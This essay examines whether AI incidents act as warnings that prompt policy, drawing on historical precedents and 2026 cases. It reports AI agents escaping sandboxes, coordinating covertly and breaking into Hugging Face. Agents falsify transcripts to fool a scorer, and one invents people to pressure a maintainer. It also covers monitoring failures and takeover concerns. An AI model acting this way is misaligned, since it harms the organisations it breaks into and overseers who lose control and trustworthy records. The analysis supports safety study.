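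Incidents can also worsen too gradually for any one of them to cause alarm. If each is 50% worse than the last, and people react only to an incident at least twice as bad as the one before, nobody ever reacts, even though the thirteenth incident is about 130 times as serious as the first. Armed robots may be an example. Police used drones to drop tear gas in 2018 and 2024, which caused local outrage but no lasting response, and by April 2026 Ukraine had captured a position using only unmanned machines. Good records would help people notice gradual change. In the 50% example, anyone who compared an incident with the one before last would find it 2.25 times as bad, which is enough to cause a reaction.

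### Sydney, the chatbot that made people laugh

Early AI failures can look too silly to be frightening. In February 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened to kill users or report them to the police, but it could do neither, so people treated the threats as a joke. Within days Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, because the strangest behaviour came in long ones. The limit made such behaviour rarer, and the public soon lost interest.

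According to Gwern, the patches never fixed the underlying problem. People later reported Sydney-like characters in other companies' models, most strikingly in a 2024 version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that hadn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. By then, a threatening chatbot was no longer news. But Llama's imitation is weak evidence of an unfixed flaw, because a model at that stage will imitate any character it has read enough about, and Llama probably learned about Sydney from web pages in its training data.

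People who laughed at Sydney's threats may have judged the incident correctly. A chatbot trained on human writing can produce threats without having any plan, so they were poor evidence of a lasting hostile aim. Harm is more likely to come if people get into the habit of laughing at such threats and do the same when a system can carry them out.

Yudkowsky and Soares, on the If Anyone Builds It website, contrast this sort of patching with NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. Engineers understood every component of the spacecraft. They identified a worn silver-plated wire near a leaky coolant line as the probable cause, and worked out how the pure-oxygen atmosphere had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers instead retrain a model until the bad behaviour is rare, usually without finding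 out what caused it. This seems right about most incidents, though Google did trace the silent shortcuts in its training run to a penalty that had reached the model's reasoning by mistake.

### Reasons to explain an event away

The people best placed to interpret an incident often have the most to lose by taking it seriously. Suppose a company sees a 0.1% chance that some odd behaviour points to a fatal flaw, and a proper investigation would cost it $1 billion in delays. If the company is worth $500 billion, its owners can lose at most that much, so their expected loss from carrying on is $0.5 billion, and carrying on looks like the better choice. But if the flaw would cost the world $550 trillion, the sum that scores 100 on Stix and colleagues' severity scale, the world's expected loss is $550 billion. This calculation leaves out the staff's own safety, which they presumably care about,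 but it shows that a company can neglect a danger even when it judges the odds correctly.

Bias can also affect whether developers act on a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence, even in their own minds, so experts will never agree on what any single observation means. In laboratory tests, AI systems have tried to escape or to blackmail their operators, and people have mostly dismissed the results. Each result had an innocent explanation, such as a contrived set-up, a low rate of occurrence, or a model that may have been only role-playing. These explanations are often good, but the problem is that a developer can nearly always find one.

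NASA's record suggests that leaders can help an organisation recognise its near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports on research by the business professor Peter Madsen, which found that NASA recognised more of them when leaders stressed a project's significance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. An AI company that is racing its rivals may find it hard to put safety first.

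### Eight conditions for a warning that works

The August 2026 LessWrong essay in favour of halting the race to superintelligence lists eight conditions a warning must meet to produce effective action. One of its test cases is a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help.

| Condition | What it requires | An AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has to happen | Plausible, because AI already helps more people to develop dangerous pathogens |
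| Timely | There is still time to respond | Doubtful, because a severe pandemic could overwhelm governments while AI development continues |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes |
| Sudden | It happens quickly enough to be felt as a single moment | Yes |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people who need to change their minds | Yes |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI played a major part, whether or not it did | Difficult |
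| Producing backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful |
| Met by an available response | Well-placed people already have a workable policy to promote | Depends on earlier preparation more than on the pandemic |

Tracing an outbreak to its source is difficult. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from and haven't settled where the 1918 influenza began. Showing that AI helped would be harder still, since a pathogen designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. An AI company could search its records for the conversations involved, but it might not have kept them, especially if its safeguards had failed to recognise them as dangerous. It might also prefer to hide what it found. A careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models, or use a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

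Even if people did blame AI for the pandemic, they would probably also use AI to develop vaccines and screen orders for synthetic DNA, so the pandemic could become an argument for faster AI development. It would also be a weak warning about loss of control, because a terrorist's misuse of an obedient AI provides hardly any evidence about whether a disobedient one would escape. A government could draw all the right lessons about biology and still be unprepared for an AI that disobeys.

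A cyberattack on essential services would be easier to blame on AI, because investigators can sometimes recognise an agent by the speed of its work. But the public already expects cyberattacks, and technical seriousness doesn't determine how strongly people react. In 2015 an attack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but it made little lasting impression on people outside cybersecurity. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They didn't touch the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, and the resulting queues for petrol led the White House to get involved.

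If each of the eight conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, a given incident would meet all eight only 17% of the time. There may be many incidents, and with ten independent ones the chance that at least one meets all eight is 84%. Some conditions, though, would fail for all ten at once. If a workable policy is ready either for every incident or for none, the chance falls to 72%, and further incidents cannot raise it above 80%. The last condition, having a workable policy ready, is therefore the most useful one to work on in advance.

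### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon explained why having a policy ready matters so much. Kingdon argued that major change becomes possible when three things coincide: a problem that people can't deny, a solution that experts have already worked out, and favourable politics, such as a shift in public mood or a new leader. This opportunity, or policy window, soon closes. Someone also has to use it, usually a person or group that has promoted the solution for years and now presents it as an answer to the current problem.

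On March 28, 1979, faulty equipment and staff mistakes caused part of a reactor core to melt at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier and added to the alarm. By December the American nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set standards and inspect plants. The federal regulator also tightened its rules on training and emergency planning, and it approved no new commercial reactors until 2012. Within the United States, the accident met all three of Kingdon's conditions. Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own procedures but did not agree on a treaty. The harm hadn't crossed a border, and the United States could fix the faults alone.

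Chernobyl was different on both counts. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and radioactive fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet Union tried to conceal the accident until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments adopted two binding treaties. The problem was undeniable, the Soviet Union was becoming more open, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had experts who could draft a treaty and members on both sides of the Cold War. Nuclear operators also founded a worldwide association modelled on the American institute created after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

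Governments agreed the treaties impressively fast, but the terms were fairly undemanding. They covered notifying other countries of an accident and helping them afterwards, not making reactors safer. When the Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating in 2011, governments agreed only to a non-binding action plan.

Governments took longer to protect the ozone layer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in products such as refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. The chemical industry held off regulation for about ten years. In 1985, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which has since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. By 1985 the UN Environment Programme had a framework for negotiations, and the chemical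 company DuPont was developing profitable substitutes, which led DuPont to support regulation. Secretary of State George Shultz helped persuade the Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, to support it too. Nobody could see or feel the hole, so a warning evidently doesn't have to be visceral to work.

COVID-19 met the first condition more fully than any of these, with an estimated 15 to 35 million excess deaths. The World Health Organization already existed, and earlier outbreaks had produced rules and proposals. Scientists developed vaccines quickly, but the politics were much less favourable. Rich countries bought up the vaccines, and the United States and China argued about the origin of the virus. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in 2025. The treaty has no direct enforcement power, the United States isn't part of it,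 and countries left the details of sharing pathogen samples unresolved.

In the earlier example, where AI capability doubles every four months and the danger is 16 times the warning level, people have 16 months to act after the warning. The American nuclear reforms and the Chernobyl treaties would have met that deadline, while the Montreal Protocol and the pandemic treaty would have missed it. No international AI body yet has the standing that the IAEA had in 1986, so the two slower agreements look like the better guide to how long an AI treaty would take. The American reforms after Three Mile Island are more encouraging about what one country and its industry can do.

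All this rests on four cases that people who write about AI governance chose because they are well documented and often discussed. Disasters that changed nothing are easier to forget, so the sample may exaggerate how often a shock leads to action. Four cases are also too few to separate the possible explanations. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as existing institutions, a clear cause, cross-border harm, aligned politics and a ready solution, can combine in 32 ways. Writers may also judge the politics favourable in hindsight because action followed. In 1984, for example, few people would have expected the Reagan administration to champion environmental regulation.

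### When a warning makes things worse

Yudkowsky and Soares describe how an AI company might respond if a terrorist used AI to make a devastating biological weapon. It could argue that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, so responsible developers must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the company could argue that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

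In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its Claude Code agent to carry out most of a cyber operation, and argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. That is probably true of cyberattacks, since defenders need to find their weaknesses before attackers do. But building more capable AI to counter misuse can increase the danger of losing control. If governments responded to a warning by funding faster AI progress, and doubling times fell from four months to three, the warning would have shortened the 16 months in the earlier example to 12.

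A film of an armed robot hunting a soldier might horrify voters, but they may still want more military robots if the robots take the place of their own soldiers in combat. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30%.

Governments can also respond to a crisis by pursuing a goal that some officials already had, even if it has little to do with the crisis. After the September 11 attacks, the United States toppled the government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares think a minor AI accident might lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, if enough politicians were ready for it. They give COVID-19 as a counterexample. Some biosecurity experts had long worried about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and even the possibility that a laboratory had caused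 the pandemic seemed a good reason to ban the riskiest ones. Yet such research continued in most of the world, and the issue became so partisan that a ban may now be harder to achieve.

### Could people react strongly, or act without a disaster?

titotal, whose simulation suggested that overconfident AIs would attack early, thinks people underestimate how violently the public reacts to new and frightening threats. The September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people and led to two decades of intrusive airport security. Chernobyl had a surprisingly low death toll, in titotal's view, yet it helped to hold back nuclear power for decades. People already worry about AI, so an AI that deliberately killed someone would meet an enormous demand for restrictions.

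An incident might not have to be deliberate to provoke a response. titotal imagines a military drone that mistakes paintball players for enemy fighters and bombs them. The manufacturer could explain that this was a glitch and not a rebellion, but the public wouldn't care about the distinction. Their reaction might be irrational, since such a clumsy system could never take over the world, but it could still slow AI development. If AI helped someone seize a small country, neighboring rulers would certainly take notice, though titotal concedes that they might start an arms race.

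One of titotal's examples, the rule that made American air passengers take off their shoes, is stronger than it looks because nobody died in the attack that led to it. Richard Reid tried and failed to detonate a bomb in his shoe in December 2001, and people saw that a disaster had almost happened. It helped that they could picture the result and that September 11 was only three months earlier. A visible AI attack on people would probably provoke a strong reaction too. But a strong reaction can be badly aimed, as the Iraq War shows, and the incidents most relevant to losing control may involve servers and falsified logs, with no victims to show on television.

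The August 2026 newsletter post that describes hoping for a warning shot as grim also argues that the political will to stop AI could come without a disaster, from job losses or from harmless events that draw attention to the problem, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The post's author has watched concern about AI grow for more than 15 years, and especially quickly since the start of 2026, and thinks most people would care if they were paying attention and understood the situation.

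The main argument is that the usual historical comparisons are misleading. Politicians could wait for a nuclear accident or a terrorist attack before acting because their own lives weren't obviously at stake. A single AI disaster could kill everyone, including them, possibly without any earlier warning. Leaders who understood this would treat AI much as they would treat a possible war with a rival power, or an alien invasion. They could understand the danger before seeing it, as governments did with nuclear weapons. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, though they couldn't agree on the details.

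Governments can take a threat seriously without seeing it, but they may still not respond with restraint. The first governments to understand nuclear weapons responded by building them, and the world had more than 60,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. Leaders who fear for their own lives are likely to favour restraint only if they believe that the technology itself will kill them. If they are more afraid of a rival getting it first, they have a reason to race.

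The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is evidence that leaders can heed a near miss. American and Soviet leaders could easily have died, and they didn't treat their survival as proof of safety. The two countries agreed on a hotline between Washington and Moscow the following June and a partial ban on nuclear tests in August, and later treaties built on those steps. But it took a frightening event to produce them, so the crisis doesn't show that leaders will act without a warning.

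ChatGPT is a closer precedent for action without any disaster. It was a surprising demonstration that led governments to study the risks of AI, but not to make binding commitments to one another. It was released in November 2022 and reached 100 million users in two months. Researchers signed open letters about the risks, the European Union amended its draft AI law, and several countries set up AI safety institutes. However, the international summit that followed at Bletchley Park in Britain produced only a non-binding declaration.

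One reader of the newsletter post agreed with it and hoped that public opinion would shift quickly, perhaps in time for the 2028 US presidential primaries. Another mostly disagreed, arguing that people form many of their beliefs emotionally and find it hard to learn from history and even harder to learn from abstract predictions. Leaders, in this reader's view, therefore won't come to fear AI just because it's logical. But the reader thought that a visceral warning could be fictional, and suggested detailed scenarios, films and even a video game.

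The near-miss experiments give that suggestion some support. Dillon and Tinsley's participants only read about imaginary hurricanes, yet descriptions of damage made them more careful than descriptions of a lucky escape did. But they gave up nothing by choosing to evacuate, whereas companies and governments would have to give up a great deal to slow down AI.

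## What did the AI incidents of 2026 reveal?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into the AI platform Hugging Face, although OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. This incident is much easier to study than most because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators all published accounts. It also led other developers to search their own records, where they found break-ins they had missed for months.

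### From a missing file to a break-in

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when the company was training new research models in sandboxes. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but the agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally. On May 12, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the store became an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. An OpenAI team saw some of this around then, but the leaders who handled the security incident in July still didn't know about the message board.

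On June 26, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. An alert came a day later, but on-call staff decided not to act on it. They had traced the activity to a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string. They had also worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The test ran for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory on July 4.

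The crash led to the first clean-up. Responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, closed the hole they had used and rebuilt the store, which also wiped the message board. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and by the following afternoon the agents were leaving each other messages again by a different method. They soon found new routes to the internet too. After the clean-up, the agents still had a shared store, some impossible tasks and plenty of time, and the main model had gone through part of its training while the first board was available.

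On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them on the board. Early on July 11, an agent made a Hugging Face server return private files, and that afternoon another ran its own commands on the company's computers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several of the company's computer clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories.

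At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Investigators couldn't establish why, though they suspected that some outside process had killed them (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Hugging Face locked out only the remaining agents, on July 13, so its defences were only partly responsible for ending the attack.

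### Who noticed what

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. On July 16, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked the company and that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face didn't know whose model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a downloadable model without restrictions, but the main model responsible was an unreleased research model taking a test.

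OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual use of credentials inside its own network, but nothing connected this to Hugging Face. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it wasn't clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

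The July 19 alert came from a separate intrusion. After losing access to Hugging Face, agents had resumed attacking OpenAI's research computers, and by July 19 they had administrator access to a cluster. On the same day, agents using a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain control of Artifactory. OpenAI might have taken considerably longer to learn about the Hugging Face attack if the agents had not also attacked its own systems.

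### Six days with the transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrusted AI, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They studied a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to send over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

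The agents organised themselves quickly. Within three hours of the first message, 53 of them had posted 1,188 messages. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, though some only briefly. Others refused because they considered the attack unethical. According to OpenAI, one agent hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, then treated another agent's "GO" message as permission.

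Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any ExploitGym task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records on Hugging Face, and METR concluded that this mattered more to them than stealing answers. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions to deceive the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contained successful small-scale trials of this.

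OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the agents expected. They could have submitted their calculated flags on the first day and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing.

Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one ((0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47). Agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw, which left no honest way to succeed on some tasks.

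The investigation covered only June 26 to July 13, dates that OpenAI chose, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. That left out the first message board in May and most of the intrusion into OpenAI's own computers. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, although METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR took no payment but accepted free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting decisions.

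The investigators also couldn't read everything themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the attackers had run on the same model. Sol made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if Sol had.

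These problems matter more for the conclusions about motive than for the counts of agents and messages, which came largely from simple searches and are very unlikely to be wrong by enough to change the overall picture. OpenAI also concluded that the agents were preoccupied with the scorer, which supports the conclusion about motive, but its report drew partly on METR's work.

### Halfway to a takeover?

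Cotra, giving a personal view after the investigation, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with what was publicly known six months earlier. In a typical earlier case, a single agent edited a test so that its own code would pass, whereas in this incident more than a thousand agents were running research projects that outlasted any one of them. Cotra expected frontier agents to be capable of a rogue deployment inside an AI company within about six months, and thought another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate them to attempt one. Later agents might hide much better and companies might cover up what they find, so people might not get another warning this clear before it's too late.

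OpenAI saw the incident as a warning shot too, but attributed the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. On this reading, the agents were trying to score well on a test in a badly isolated environment. One of Cotra's readers similarly thought that the agents might just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communication and concealment happened to help. Another wondered why OpenAI hadn't used computers with no connection to anything else.

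Both sides accept the same account of the agents' motives. They disagree about what will happen next, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something, which is odd for an agent that cares only about its own score. But most of them had little to lose, because recruiters looked for agents that had little of their computing budget left or believed they had already disqualified themselves, and many of the tasks were impossible anyway. Cotra's stronger evidence is that the agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. In Carlsmith's terms, that looks like an aim extending beyond the agent's own episode, though it could also be a habit left over from training in teamwork.

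The evidence on deception favours the view that the agents were pursuing test scores. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying records were trying to fool the automated scorer. They made no apparent effort to disguise that reasoning, and OpenAI's technical report found little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. An AI hiding a plan from people would be unlikely to write it where they could read it. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have been much sneakier if they had been worried about people instead of the scorer. This seems right about their skills, but it is a claim about what agents with different concerns would have done.

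OpenAI also found that the tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it used the instructions and software its customers get. This suggests the behaviour depends heavily on the set-up. The behaviour still matters at the lower rate, because customers run far more agents than testers do. If 1% of test runs led to a break-in, a 100-fold reduction would still leave 100 break-ins in every million ordinary runs.

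The agents' actions after they gained control of OpenAI's computers could best distinguish the two readings, because they could then do far more than cheat on a test. METR's investigation didn't cover those actions. According to OpenAI's technical report, an earlier attack on the company's infrastructure, which began on July 9, was meant to make a test target run software that the agent controlled, so that the agent could complete its task. This again suggests that the agent was pursuing a high score. The report's account of July 19 reveals less about motive. Agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud services and may have exposed a few internal systems to the internet. Copying themselves elsewhere or interfering with the training of later models would have been strong evidence for something more like a rogue deployment.

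The test-score reading therefore explains the agents' motives better, but it is only partly reassuring, because a developer still loses control of its computers if an agent seizes them to get a better score. Cotra's figure is hard to defend as a measurement, since nobody has a scale on which a takeover is 100%. It is easier to defend the concern behind it, because the agents could already break into well-defended systems and lacked only a reason to hide from people.

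### What turned up when others looked

Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. The instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

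Break-ins this rare are hard to find by spot checks. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts out of the 141,006 would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 55,000.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs and didn't stop. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026. It published the package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The newest of the three, a research model, stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and noted that three cases weren't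 a proper comparison between models.

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's first review overlooked a batch of transcripts that included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR. Meta also disclosed in August that a model in development had hacked an outside system because of a testing company's error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

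A smaller case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was in one way more worrying, because an agent tried to deceive a person rather than a scoring program, as the agents at OpenAI had. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

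In some of the AISI runs, agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the faulty instructions that made it look unsolvable in other runs don't fully explain what happened. But the 10 runs weren't independent, because most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused what it had left online. AISI was also unsure how far the agents believed they were acting in the real world.

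Another OpenAI agent escaped on September 20, despite the security upgrades the company had made after the Hugging Face attack (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during a training run, but found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot service. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. A delay of that length could matter, since the attackers in July had needed less than 13 hours to spread across several Hugging Face clusters. The breach suggests that better isolation will not be easy, although this agent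 did much less with its access than the ones in July.

Later that week, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found keys for accessing government data in one case and reposted public information elsewhere on the internet in another. The agents don't appear to have revealed anything that wasn't already public.

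In July, OpenAI described a case in which monitoring worked. An internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, had misbehaved in ways the company's tests hadn't captured. OpenAI noticed because it was monitoring a small group of users closely. It paused access and wrote new tests before letting people use the model again.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 similar cases from its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 and later updates, all involving agents that clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests, took 24 from public documents, and learned of two from companies that wished to stay anonymous. In 25 cases, the agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring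 could have caught every case.

The absence of successful cover-ups among the 44 cases is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that had successfully erased the evidence wouldn't be on the list. The rule of thumb for tests would rule out a rate above about 7% in an ordinary sample of that size, but it doesn't apply here. METR acknowledges that such cases would be missing, and says it can't exclude much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. The list also doesn't show which company has the worst agents. Anthropic's published reports supplied 21 of the cases, which may mostly reflect how much Anthropic publishes.

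### Which warnings could still go missing

The 2026 incidents are some evidence against the idea that current models would give no sign of misbehaviour until they could win. Agents attacked real organisations long before they could have held on to what they took. This supports Christiano's forecast that AIs would commit lesser crimes well before any takeover attempt. But some agents declined to join the attack, and an AI waiting for a better opportunity could have done the same, so the incidents can't rule out that such an AI exists.

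There is clearer evidence that people noticed problems and didn't act, at least inside OpenAI. One team saw the message board in late May, on-call staff found it in late June, and responders discovered a serious break-in on July 5. Any of these discoveries could have led to a longer halt. OpenAI says its present system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may slightly overstate the system's performance, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. An alert also helps only if the person who receives it stops the test, and the person who received one in June didn't.

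The incidents bear most directly on whether people notice at all.

| Incident | Began | When the organisation running the agents recognised it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | Gathering transcripts for METR |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April | July 24 | A review after OpenAI's announcement |
| Hugging Face attack | July 11 | July 20 | An alert about a different intrusion |
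| AISI's test | July 25 | July 28 | Unusual network traffic |
| OpenAI's September escape | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | Monitoring of the training run |

The delays shrink from about seven months to 15 minutes. Some of that improvement is surely real, because companies began watching their agents more closely after July. But the table would probably show a similar pattern even if nothing had improved, since it can include only incidents that people have already found. If a break-in that started in September 2026 stays hidden as long as Anthropic's January case did, nobody will know about it until April 2027.

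## Did companies and governments act on the 2026 incidents?

OpenAI changed how it trained and tested its models within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and by the end of November its leaders wanted rival companies to agree on limits on AI capabilities. Governments mostly drafted bills, held hearings and went to court.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | Not law |
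| July 28 | "Pacing the Frontier" | Statement | No international system yet |
| August | OpenAI's first training pause | Change in practice | Over |
| August 24 | Containment rules for the FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Not law |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI's second pause | Change in practice | Over |
| September 30 | Senate hearing on rogue AI | Statements | No law has followed |
| November 16 | California's suit against OpenAI | Lawsuit | Undecided |
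| November 18 | OpenAI's account of its offline training and 35-second halt | Change in practice | In use |
| November 19 | House AI safety caucus | Statement | Newly formed |
| November 30 | Shared limits on AI capability | Proposal | Not agreed |

None of these is a new binding rule.

### What OpenAI changed

As an emergency measure, OpenAI first stopped research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then checked each job before letting it restart. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI was responding partly to the attack and partly to early evidence that its Astra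 model might have critical hacking abilities.

OpenAI also changed what staff must do after an alarm. In June, on-call staff had looked into suspicious activity and let the test continue. Now, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the run if they can't. Before July, OpenAI hadn't monitored every research run in which models used tools. It now monitors all such training and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them, which the company probably wouldn't have accepted if it only wanted to look careful.

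The escape on September 20 showed that the 30-minute rule wasn't enough. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a person acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but nobody stopped the run by hand for another two and a half hours. If the rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. It also decided to retrain the escaped model from scratch.

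The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. In the earlier example, where people have 16 months between the warning and the point of no return, a complete pause of that length would add about 5%. These pauses were partial and affected only OpenAI, so their main value was in what the company did with the time.

On November 18, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trains frontier models without live internet access. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer underneath, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has groups of its strongest models continually attack these barriers. The findings in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* include escapes from hardened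 virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is much better for OpenAI to find these holes than for an escaping agent to do so, but nobody knows how many remain.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, about 250 times faster than the manual shutdown in September. The output also stops if the system itself breaks down. The system would have shortened the September escape, but it wouldn't have helped in June, when staff saw the activity and chose not to intervene.

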